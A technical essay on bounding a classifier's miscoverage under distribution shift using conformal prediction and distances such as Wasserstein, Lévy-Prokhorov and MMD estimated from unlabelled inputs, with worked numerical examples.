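# Estimating distribution shift from unlabelled inputs to bound a model's miscoverage

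## Prediction sets, miscoverage and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer tested a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. A hospital may buy a classifier whose maker tested it on images from other scanners, or a bank may keep using a credit model after its applicants have changed. The error rate from the test then describes a different population from the one on which the model is used. Developers can label a fresh sample and test again, but labels can be slow and expensive to obtain. A bank learns years later who defaulted, and a biopsy costs far more than a scan. Inputs cost almost nothing to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the shift from inputs alone and use that measurement to set an upper limit on the model's failure rate.

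The validation data are the labelled data on which the developer tested the model and set its thresholds, and P is their distribution. The conformal prediction literature calls them calibration data. The deployment inputs are the inputs the model receives in use. They have distribution Q, and here they have no labels.

The failure in question is often miscoverage, the share of cases whose true label lies outside the classifier's prediction set. A prediction set is a set of labels that the classifier returns instead of a single label. The developer picks a target miscoverage rate, alpha. If alpha is 0.1, the sets should contain the true label nine times in ten. A model can meet this target by returning every label every time, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, so a useful method also keeps the sets small.

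### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction in the early 2000s as a way to attach such a rate to any model, good or bad. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for fitting the model apart from the validation data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that takes only a few lines of code:

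1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits an input badly according to the model. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to the label will do.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n validation cases.
3. Sort these scores from low to high and take as threshold the one in position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. This is the adjusted (1 − alpha) quantile.
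4. For a new input, score every possible label. Every label that scores at or below the threshold enters the prediction set.

Suppose ten validation cases have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.90, and alpha is 0.2. The position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.62. For a new photograph, the model gives probabilities of 0.55 to cat, 0.40 to dog and 0.05 to rabbit. Their scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, so the prediction set contains cat and dog.

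The threshold is the ninth-lowest of the ten old scores because the eighth, although it covers 80% of the old cases, would cover a new case less than 80% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones and no two scores tie, the new case's true-label score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all eleven scores are ranked. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that score is among the lowest nine, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. With the eighth score as the threshold, the probability would be 8/11, or about 73%.

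The same counting shows that, in general, coverage (the chance that the set contains the true label) is at least 1 − alpha and, without ties, at most 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1). This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets, and so does a small validation sample. With ten scores and alpha at 0.05, for example, the position comes to 11. There is no eleventh score, so the prediction set has to contain every label, and the guarantee is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

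The 82% is also an average over all the validation samples that the developer might have drawn, so the coverage from any one sample can be lower. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a result of Vovk's for the long-run coverage of one fixed sample. With ten scores and alpha at 0.2, this coverage follows a Beta(9, 2) distribution, so about 15% of samples lead to a threshold whose real coverage is below 70%, even without shift. With 1,000 validation cases and alpha at 0.1, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about a thousand.

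### Exchangeability and the coverage gap

The argument above requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the scores. This follows from exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are too, because every order is equally likely, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, so the proof no longer applies once Q differs from P.

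The proof needs only the scores to be exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives this as the practical rule that validation scores must be representative of the scores in deployment. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that this weaker condition helps when the inputs drift only in features the model ignores, because the scores may then hardly change. They also show the opposite case on real records of electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period.

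A toy case from Angelopoulos and Bates shows that a change in group proportions alone can lower coverage. Group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and the prediction sets always contain the true label for people in A and never for people in B. Coverage is therefore 90%, which matches the target. If B instead makes up 40% of the people the model is used on, coverage drops to 60%, even though no one's label has become harder to predict.

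The coverage gap is the difference between coverage on validation data and coverage in deployment, here 30 percentage points. Let F_P be the cumulative distribution of the true-label scores under P, so that F_P at the threshold is the share of validation scores at or below it, and let F_Q be the same for deployment. The coverage gap is the vertical distance between the two curves at the threshold.

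Definitions of the coverage gap differ in whether they keep its sign. Barber and colleagues subtract deployment coverage from 1 − alpha, so a positive gap is a loss of coverage. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute difference, because sets that cover too often are needlessly large. Only the loss matters for a safety claim, and a bound on the absolute difference also limits the loss.

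### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors either as p(x) p(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the label probabilities for a given input, or as p(y) p(x | y), the distribution of labels times the distribution of inputs for a given label. The standard kinds of shift change one factor and hold another fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them, where a drawn cat still has the label "cat". The change in the mix of groups A and B above is also a covariate shift if the label probabilities within each group stay the same.

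In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online edition of Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so people in different regions label the same drink differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a change in the cut-off above which a continuous measurement counts as positive. For example, if doctors lower the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes, some patients' labels change even though their blood sugar does not. Such a shift can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, in which case unlabelled inputs can't be used to detect it.

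In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu and 20% of other patients have a cough in every season, and that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu in summer and 40% in winter. From summer to winter, the share of patients with a cough rises from 26% to 44%, so p(x) changes. The probability that a coughing patient has flu also rises, from 31% to 73%, so p(y | x) changes too. Label shift therefore usually breaks the covariate-shift assumption that p(y | x) stays fixed.

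*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classifies rising wages as covariate shift and a sudden change in loan policy as concept shift. The first classification holds only if applicants with a given income remain as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, the same salary buys less, and p(y | x) has probably changed too. Checking whether it has changed requires some repayment data, because income data alone cannot show this.

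Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can be restored exactly under pure covariate shift by weighting each validation score in proportion to the ratio of Q to P at its input, so that the threshold reflects the mix of inputs in deployment. The user has to know or estimate that ratio, which is hard for images or text. The theorem also requires the ratio to be finite everywhere. This condition fails if validation contains only photographs and deployment contains cartoons, because no reweighting of photographs produces a cartoon. A distance between the two sets of inputs is still defined in that case, which is part of the appeal of using one.

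### Moving mass: W1, W-infinity and total variation

Take the simplest possible input, a loan applicant's yearly income, and let it have only three values.

| Income (thousand euros) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in validation data, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share in deployment inputs, Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cumulative share, P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative share, Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

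The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Moving 0.3 of the mass from 20 to 40 turns P into Q, and the average distance over all the mass is 0.3 × 20 = 6. No other plan can have a smaller average, because the mean income rises from 27 to 33, and mass that moves by less than 6 on average cannot raise the mean by 6. W1 is therefore 6, in thousands of euros. It is measured in the units of the input, so a lender who recorded incomes in dollars would get a different number for the same shift.

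In general a transport plan is a coupling: a joint distribution π of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. The plan moves mass from x to x′, and c(x, x′) is the distance between them. With Γ(P, Q) for the set of all couplings,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\int c(x,x')\,d\pi(x,x').$$

The infimum matters. A clumsy plan that pairs validation and deployment incomes at random would cost 10 in the example, and that figure only shows that W1 is no greater than 10. When the input is a single number, Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use a formula that needs no search over plans:

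$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_{\mathbb{R}}\left|F_P(z)-F_Q(z)\right|dz.$$

This is the area between the two cumulative curves. In the table the curves differ by 0.3 from 20 to 30 and again from 30 to 40, so the area is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Nonconformity scores are single numbers, so the calculation amounts to sorting two lists, a shortcut that doesn't work for images.

Another plan in the example moves 0.3 from 20 to 30 and another 0.3 from 30 to 40. Its total cost is also 6, the minimum, but no mass travels further than 10. W-infinity is the smallest distance d for which some plan moves no mass further than d, so here it equals 10. It is also the limit, as p grows, of the p-th root of the coupling formula with c raised to the power p. W-infinity is a much stricter measure than W1. If one deployment applicant in a million earns ten million euros, W1 rises by about ten euros, while W-infinity rises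 to nearly ten million.

Total variation ignores distance altogether. It is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\left|P(A)-Q(A)\right|.$$

In the table, the total variation is 0.3, which is the difference between the two distributions in the probability of the event "income is 20". Total variation looks ideal for bounding miscoverage because "the true label lies in the prediction set" is also an event. For a fixed threshold, the coverage gap therefore cannot exceed the total variation between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and this requires no assumption about the model. Under pure covariate shift, the total variation between the input distributions would be enough.

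Total variation is hard to estimate from samples. If two samples of a thousand incomes, exact to many decimals, are drawn from the same distribution, practically no value occurs in both. The event "income is one of the values in sample one" then has a frequency of 100% in one sample and about 0% in the other, so the estimate is near 1 when the true value is 0. Larger samples do not help. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) contains the formal result that the plug-in estimate of total variation is not consistent, meaning it need not approach the true value however much data one collects. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports the same result and lists W1 among the distances whose plug-in estimates do converge on bounded spaces, although the number of samples needed grows with the dimension of the input.

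In general, no estimator can reliably recover total variation from samples. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) constructs distributions that are far apart in total variation but hard to distinguish from samples. The paper uses this construction to prove that estimates of Wasserstein distances must converge slowly, so W1 is also hard to estimate. An analyst can assume a parametric form for P and Q and use it to estimate total variation, but the bound then depends on that assumption.

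Even a known total variation may give a useless bound on miscoverage. If all validation incomes are even numbers of euros and the deployment incomes are the same incomes plus one euro, total variation is 1, its maximum, although W1 is only one euro. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) gives a less contrived example, in which the loss of coverage allowed by a total-variation bound tends to 2, or 200 percentage points. A bound based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves, still gives 90% coverage in that example.

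W1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be small even when coverage changes a lot. Suppose every true-label score is 0.61 in validation and 0.63 in deployment, and the threshold is 0.62. The W1 distance between the score distributions is only 0.02, but coverage falls from 100% to zero. A small W1 between scores limits the coverage gap only if the scores are not concentrated near the threshold. A small W1 between inputs limits how much the scores shift only if the score changes gradually with the input. The user has to make both of these assumptions about the model and the data.

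### From sample to evidence

Getting a defensible figure for miscoverage therefore takes six steps. The numbers below are invented and continue the income example.

1. **Sample.** Draw inputs that represent P and inputs that represent Q. A week of applications from one branch represents that week in that branch.
2. **Distance.** Compute W1 between the two samples. Say it is 6 thousand euros.
3. **Confidence limit.** Samples differ from their populations by chance, so the user replaces the estimate with an upper confidence limit, a value that the true distance exceeds with at most a stated probability. Say 7.5, at 5%.
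4. **Transfer inequality.** This is the theorem that converts a distance between inputs into a limit on the coverage gap. In the version of Xu and colleagues, for models that predict a number, the gap under pure covariate shift is at most the square root of 2 × L × κ × W1. Here κ is the Lipschitz constant of the score, the most that it can change per unit of input, and L is a ceiling on the density of the validation scores. With κ at 0.002 per thousand euros and L at 3, the limit is the square root of 0.09, or 30 percentage points.
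5. **Bound.** With alpha at 0.1, and validation coverage at its nominal 90%, miscoverage in deployment is at most 40%. If κ were ten times as large, the same sum would pass 100% and the bound would be vacuous.
6. **Evidence.** Someone other than the developer has to be able to rely on the 40%, for instance in conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal or standard requirements before it goes on the market. That person needs the samples and the arithmetic, and also a reason to believe κ, L and the claim that the label probabilities stayed put.

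## Choosing the samples, the representation and the distance

An analyst has to choose which inputs to compare, whether to compare them as raw inputs, features or scores, and which distance to use. Trying several options and keeping the smallest distance can make many shifts look harmless, so the analyst should set these choices in a written plan before anyone sees the deployment inputs.

### The two samples

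As in split conformal prediction, the sample from P must exclude the training data. A network may give the true labels of its training images a probability of 0.99. The nonconformity scores of those images are then close to zero, and a threshold computed from them is too low for new images. Training also tends to cluster the features of training images more tightly than those of new images, so a distance measured from them can be well above zero even when nothing has shifted. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting whether an updated model will do worse on the old data, and measures the distance from training inputs. Its bound therefore has two extra terms, one for each model, for the difference between the model's loss on training data and on new data.

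A learned representation needs to be fitted on data separate from the validation and deployment inputs. The usual confidence limits treat the features as fixed, so they would no longer apply if the analyst tuned the features on those inputs. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) fit their representation on a separate labelled sample before they compare the two distributions.

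The bound holds only for the period, sites and users that the deployment sample represents, and a long window can hide changes within it. Suppose half the validation photographs come from phones and half from a special camera, and a hospital uses only phones for two weeks and only the camera for the next two. Over the four weeks the inputs have the same distribution as in validation, so W1 is zero. Coverage could still be 98% in the first two weeks and 82% in the last two. The distance for the whole window is at most the average of the distances for its parts, so an analyst who needs a bound for each week has to measure the distance separately for each one.

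Applying the bound to next month assumes that the inputs will not shift further. A developer can handle this by fixing the permitted shift first. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, allow the limit on W1 to be either a design value or an upper confidence limit from data. With a design value of 0.05, the developer can check whether W1 for each new window stays within that limit.

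Dependence between inputs reduces the information in a sample. If a hospital's 2,000 photographs show 100 patients, with 20 nearly identical pictures of each, the sample is closer to 100 independent draws than to 2,000. The standard confidence limits assume independent draws, so they would be too narrow. Taking one photograph per patient at random avoids this problem, though an outbreak or a broken lamp can still make a whole week's pictures resemble each other.

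Filtering changes the population that the sample represents. If the hospital's software discards blurred photographs before saving them, but the classifier receives them all, the saved files understate the shift. Filtering can also break the covariate-shift assumption. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as the result of sampling that depends on the features. For example, a bank's validation data need repayment records, so they contain only applicants who received loans. If the bank grants loans by a rule based only on recorded income, its selection fits this description. But if a loan officer also interviews the applicants and turns away the unreliable ones, the people in the validation data repay more often than other applicants with the same income, so the selection creates a concept shift between P and Q.

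### Raw inputs, features or scores

Measuring distance between raw inputs loses no information and directly compares what the model receives, but it is usually a poor choice for images. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes most of its pixels, although a person would see the same shirt. Anjidani and colleagues call transport on raw pixels "semantically meaningless" and often unstable to compute.

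They instead use features from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with fixed weights. To relate distances between features to distances between images, they assume that the feature map is bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between any two images' features is at least a fixed fraction, and at most a fixed multiple, of the distance between the images. The lower limit is a strong assumption because a standard ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, and any continuous map of that kind gives some different images the same features. The assumption might still hold if only realistic photographs are considered, but a user would have to show that.

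Anjidani and colleagues account for the conversion with a scale factor, which they treat as a setting to be reported, with a default of 1 for normalised features. If the true factor is 3, using the default makes the shift term in the bound a third of what it should be. Their tests mostly concern ranking. For 20 candidate updates of an image model, a simplified score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true harm. This is good evidence that the score can sort updates from safer to riskier, but it doesn't show that the scale is right, which the bound requires.

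The conversion back to pixels is unnecessary if the classifier computes its scores from the features. The analyst can then measure both the distance and the Lipschitz constant in feature space, provided the label probabilities for given features are the same in validation and deployment.

The third option is to compare scores, which Correia and Louizos do because a shift of any type affects coverage only through the score distribution, and because scores are single numbers. However, the relevant score is the true label's, and an analyst without labels cannot tell which of the possible labels' scores that is. Coverage can also vary among inputs even when the overall score distributions match, a limitation that *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out to address. In the hospital example above, the score distribution over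 the four weeks could match validation exactly while coverage was 82% for one type of camera.

### Scale

Suppose the analyst multiplies every feature by a constant c. Every distance between two inputs grows by a factor of c, and so does the cost of every transport plan, so W1 becomes c times as large. The scores stay the same, but a given change in score now takes c times as much movement, so the Lipschitz constant κ becomes κ/c. Their product does not change:

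$$\frac{\kappa}{c}\times c\,W_1=\kappa\,W_1.$$

In the income example, the upper limit on W1 was 7.5 thousand euros and κ was 0.002 per thousand euros, so their product was 0.015. In single euros, the limit is 7,500 and κ is 0.000002, and the product is the same. The bound uses only this product, because Xu and colleagues prove that, under pure covariate shift, the W1 distance between score distributions is at most κ times the W1 distance between input distributions. A reader therefore cannot bound miscoverage from a reported W1 of 7,500, or of 0.02, without the scale and the matching κ.

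The choice of norm, the rule for measuring the length of a difference, has the same effect. If each of an image's 150,528 pixel values changes by 0.01, the total change is about 3.9 in the Euclidean norm but 0.01 in the norm that takes the largest single change. Gokavarapu and colleagues define W1 and the Lipschitz constant with the same norm for this reason. An analyst who takes κ from one source and W1 from another has to check that both use the same norm.

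Scaling features separately changes the product of κ and W1. Suppose a score depends only on an applicant's age, with κ at 0.01 per year, and all incomes rise by 6 thousand euros while ages stay the same. With Euclidean distance on age in years and income in thousands of euros, W1 is 6 and the product is 0.06, although no score has changed. If the analyst divides incomes by ten, W1 falls to 0.6 and the product to 0.006, which is still a valid bound. κ stays at 0.01 because the score ignores income. Rescaling a feature that the score uses can change κ, so the analyst has to recompute it after every rescaling.

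### How a feature map can hide a shift

Shrinking a feature to zero is the same as dropping it. In the simplest case this does no harm. Jiao and colleagues describe a coordinate that shifts but is independent of everything that matters for the label, so correcting for it only adds noise.

Dropping a feature that affects the label can hide a shift in the inputs and turn a covariate shift into a concept shift. Suppose a lender's applicants repay with a probability of 95% if they have little debt and 70% if they have a lot, whatever their income. At every income level, 80% of applicants have little debt in validation but only 40% do in deployment, while the distribution of incomes stays the same. If the inputs are income and debt, this is a pure covariate shift. If the analyst keeps only income, W1 between the validation and deployment inputs is zero, even though the probability of repayment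 at any given income has fallen from 90% to 80%.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that this problem is general. In one example, a single measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and its mean is 0 in the negative class and 1.5 in the positive class. In validation, 30% of cases are positive. In deployment, the average measurement rises to 2.5, but the label probabilities for a given measurement stay the same, so about 76% of cases are positive. If the analyst records only whether the measurement exceeds 1, and assumes that the label probabilities above and below 1 have stayed the same, the estimated share is about 60%.

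Tasche also proves that when every kind of input in deployment also occurs in validation, a feature map is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift if and only if the features are sufficient. Sufficient features contain all the information about the label that the full inputs contain. Sufficiency depends only on P, so labelled validation data can provide evidence against it. If a model predicts the labels better from the full inputs than any model does from the features, the features are not sufficient. Failure to find such a model is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because one may still exist.

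Some developers train features to have the same distribution in validation and deployment. Tasche notes that these "domain-invariant" representations can lose covariate shift in the same way. A W1 near zero between such features shows that the training worked, but the inputs may still have shifted.

### Comparing the distances

Several common distances have one form, which *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives as the largest difference in expected value over a class H of test functions:

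$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\left|\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_Q[h]\right|.$$

The result is total variation if H contains the indicator of every event, and W1 if H contains all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a class that depends on a kernel, a function that rates how similar two inputs are. A distance of this form bounds the change in average loss directly if the loss, as a function of the input, is a known multiple of a function in H.

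The last column below shows six distances computed on the income example, in thousands of euros where the distance has a unit. The MMD values use a Gaussian kernel.

| Distance | What it detects | What it can bound | Income example |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Average movement of mass | Average loss; with a density limit, also the coverage gap | 6 |
| W-infinity | Furthest movement that any mass needs | Rise in the threshold that keeps coverage | 10 |
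| Lévy-Prokhorov | Share of mass that must move further than a tolerance ε | Rise in the threshold together with a loss of coverage | 0.3 at ε = 5; 0 at ε = 10 |
| MMD | Differences visible at the kernel's width | Average loss, if its norm in the kernel's space is known | 0.39 at width 10; 0.006 at width 1,000 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | Average movement along single directions | Nothing directly | 6 |
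| Fréchet | Changes in mean and covariance | Nothing, unless both distributions are normal | 6 |

The function that indicates whether a score lies below the threshold jumps at the threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The square-root bound of Xu and colleagues therefore requires the scores to have a bounded density. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) gives the general result behind this bound, which requires only one of the two distributions to have a bounded density.

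W-infinity suits shifts that move every input a little, such as sensor noise. If no score moves by more than 0.03, raising the threshold by 0.03 preserves coverage. W-infinity is a poor measure of changing proportions. If photographs and cartoons form two tight clusters, a rise in the share of cartoons from 10% to 11% counts as much as a rise to 60%.

The Lévy-Prokhorov distance handles both kinds of change. In the version of Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, the user picks a tolerance ε, and the distance is the smallest share of mass that any transport plan has to move further than ε:

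$$LP_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\pi\{\|x-x'\|>\varepsilon\}.$$

When ε is zero, this distance is total variation. A distance of at most ρ is provably equivalent to a shift in two stages, in which all the mass first moves by at most ε and then a share of at most ρ moves anywhere. *When Environments Shift* (2026) shows how to adjust the prediction sets when ε and ρ describe a shift in the scores. The developer raises the quantile level from 1 − alpha to 1 − alpha + ρ and adds ε to the resulting threshold. With alpha at 0.1 and ρ at 0.05, the developer takes the 95% quantile and adds ε. If ρ exceeds alpha, the level passes 100% and the sets have to contain every label.

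The Lévy-Prokhorov distance is far less sensitive to rare outliers than W1. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* gives the example of a distribution with a share 1/n of its mass at n and the rest at zero. Its W1 distance from a distribution with all its mass at zero is 1 for every n, while the share that has to move, 1/n, approaches zero as n grows. An estimate of W1 also gives an upper bound on the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. If mass moves by 0.02 on average, at most 5% of it can move further than 0.4, because moving 5% by 0.4 already gives an average of 0.02. However, Aolaritei and colleagues define their shift on inputs and labels together, so only part of it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

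MMD is often easier to estimate than W1 in high dimensions, and Anjidani and colleagues offer it as an alternative. Their bound multiplies MMD by the norm, in the kernel's function space, of the model's risk as a function of the input. This works badly for miscoverage, because the chance of a miss usually jumps where the prediction set gains or loses a label. A Gaussian kernel's space contains only smooth functions, so a chance of a miss that jumps has infinite norm, which makes the bound vacuous.

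In one experiment in the same paper, MMD and the error moved in opposite directions. Anjidani and colleagues fine-tuned a model for photographs on paintings chosen to reduce MMD. As the number of labelled paintings rose from 50 to 250, MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in risk on the original photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48. When they chose paintings to reduce W1 instead, the change in risk shrank from 5.82 to 5.11, which is still more than 4.48. The model changed during the experiment, so we cannot conclude from these results that either distance is better for a fixed model.

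Sliced Wasserstein distance projects the inputs onto many random directions, computes W1 along each and averages the results. This is fast, but a projection never moves points farther apart, so the result is never larger than W1 and can be far smaller. If all inputs in a 512-dimensional feature space move by the same amount in the same direction, the sliced distance is about 28 times smaller than W1. Substituting it for W1 would therefore invalidate a bound on miscoverage.

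The Fréchet distance, which researchers use to score image generators, compares only means and covariances. A distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. The distance can still serve as an alarm, since a large value shows that the distribution has changed.

### An invented running example

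In this invented example, a hospital uses a classifier that sorts skin photographs into ten diagnoses and returns 90% prediction sets, so alpha is 0.1. The developer has 2,000 labelled validation photographs that were not used in training. The threshold is the 1,801st-lowest of their true-label scores, and without shift its long-run coverage would typically lie between 88.7% and 91.3%.

The hospital supplies 2,000 unlabelled deployment photographs, one per patient, drawn at random from all those that reached the classifier in four weeks, before any filtering. The analyst measures the W1 distance between the two samples, using the features from which the classifier computes its scores.

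The developer scaled these features to diameter 1, so no two inputs are more than 1 apart. The classifier keeps new inputs within this limit by projecting any feature vector outside a ball of radius one half onto the ball's surface. W1 therefore cannot exceed 1, and a value of 0.05 means that probability mass has to move an average of one twentieth of the diameter. Whether 0.05 is large depends on κ in the same features.

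## Estimating the distance from two finite samples

The analyst can compute the exact W1 distance between the hospital's two samples of 2,000 feature vectors. But the bound on miscoverage depends on the distance between P and Q, which nobody can observe, so the analyst adds a margin for sampling error to the sample distance.

### Computing the sample distance

If each input is a single number and the samples have the same size, the analyst can compute W1 by sorting both samples, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences. For example, if the validation values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and the deployment values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so W1 is 0.1. Sorting takes about n log n steps, which is fast even for millions of values. If the sizes differ, the analyst can compute W1 as the area between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves.

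Feature vectors have no natural order, so the analyst has to search over transport plans. Let c_ij be the distance between validation input i and deployment input j, and let γ_ij be the mass that the plan moves from i to j. The best plan solves a linear programme:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\gamma_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1n\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1m\ \text{ for all } j.$$

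The constraints ensure that all the mass at each validation input is moved and that each deployment input receives its full share. The hospital's problem has 4 million unknowns. Exact algorithms need about n³ steps (Papp and Sherlock, 2022, *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*). For n = 2,000 that is 8 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Samples ten times as large would take a thousand times as long.

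For large samples, analysts often use entropic regularisation. This adds a penalty to the cost, λ times the relative entropy between the plan and one that pairs inputs at random. The penalty favours plans that spread mass widely, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best one by simple rescaling:

1. Fill a table with the values exp(−c_ij/λ), so that close pairs get large entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it sum to 1/n.
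3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it sum to 1/m. This slightly disturbs the row sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the sums are nearly right.

Suppose the validation inputs are 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs are 0.1 and 0.9, so W1 is 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the algorithm sends 17% of the mass to the farther deployment input, and its plan moves the mass an average distance of 0.23. With λ at 0.1, the average distance is 0.1003. A smaller λ gives a better plan but takes more rounds.

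Each round of Sinkhorn's algorithm takes about n² steps. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as about n² log(n)/ε² steps for an accuracy of ε. For 2,000 inputs and an accuracy of 0.01, this is more than n³ steps. Both formulas leave out constants, and Sinkhorn's algorithm runs well on graphics processors. Still, the hospital's samples are small enough for an exact solver.

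Another way to save time is to split both samples at random into ten batches of 200 and solve each pair of batches separately. The ten plans together form a plan for the full samples, and the work falls by a factor of about 100.

### Which outputs can support an upper bound

The sample W1 is the minimum cost over all plans that satisfy the constraints above, so every such plan costs at least as much as the sample W1. An analyst can therefore use the cost of a regularised or batched plan in an upper bound, which stays valid but becomes looser. For two samples of size n, Sinkhorn's plan costs at most λ ln(n) more than the best plan. With λ = 0.001 and n = 2,000, the excess is at most 0.0076.

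Software can return several other numbers, some of which may be too low.

| Output | Compared with the sample W1 | Can it support an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | Equal | Yes |
| Cost of a feasible plan | Equal or larger | Yes |
| Cost of a plan whose row sums are slightly wrong | Larger or smaller | Yes, after a correction |
| Cost plus λ times relative entropy, at the optimum | Equal or larger | Yes |
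| Cost minus λ times the plan's own entropy, at the optimum | Smaller | No |
| Debiased Sinkhorn divergence | Larger or smaller | No |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Equal or smaller | No |
| Difference in the mean of one function with Lipschitz constant 1 | Equal or smaller | No |

The correction in the third row is needed because Sinkhorn's algorithm usually stops before all the sums are exact. If a share s of the mass is in the wrong rows, moving it to the right ones increases the transport cost by at most s × D, where D is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Adding s × D to the computed transport cost therefore gives a valid upper bound.

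The two entropy rows are two common ways to write the same penalty. Both give the same plan, but the reported objective can be above or below W1, so the analyst should compute the plan's transport cost directly instead of relying on the objective.

Chizat and colleagues define the debiased Sinkhorn divergence as

$$S_\lambda(P,Q)=T_\lambda(P,Q)-\tfrac12\left(T_\lambda(P,P)+T_\lambda(Q,Q)\right),$$

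where T_λ is the regularised cost, with squared distances. The subtraction makes the divergence zero when P and Q are equal. For smooth distributions, it also reduces the error from regularisation to the order of λ², which makes the divergence a good estimator of the squared W2 distance (the version of W1 that averages squared movements). However, the remaining error can have either sign. As λ grows, the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two means. If P has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and Q has all its mass at 0, the means are equal and the divergence approaches zero, although W1 is 1.

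Sliced distances are easy to estimate. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) proves that, under a moment condition, the estimation error falls at a rate of about √(log(n)/n) in any dimension. The fast rate doesn't help with an upper bound, because even an exact sliced distance can be far below W1.

*Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) studies W1 after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions. The error in estimating this smoothed distance falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. By the triangle inequality, the ordinary W1 is at most the smoothed distance plus 2σ√d, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and σ = 0.01, the 2σ√d term is 0.089, nearly twice the distance the hospital measured.

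### Why two samples from one distribution lie apart

Suppose an input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, both in validation and in deployment, and the analyst draws 100 inputs from each. The W1 distance between the samples is the absolute difference between their shares of ones. The true distance is zero, but the distance between the samples averages about 0.056.

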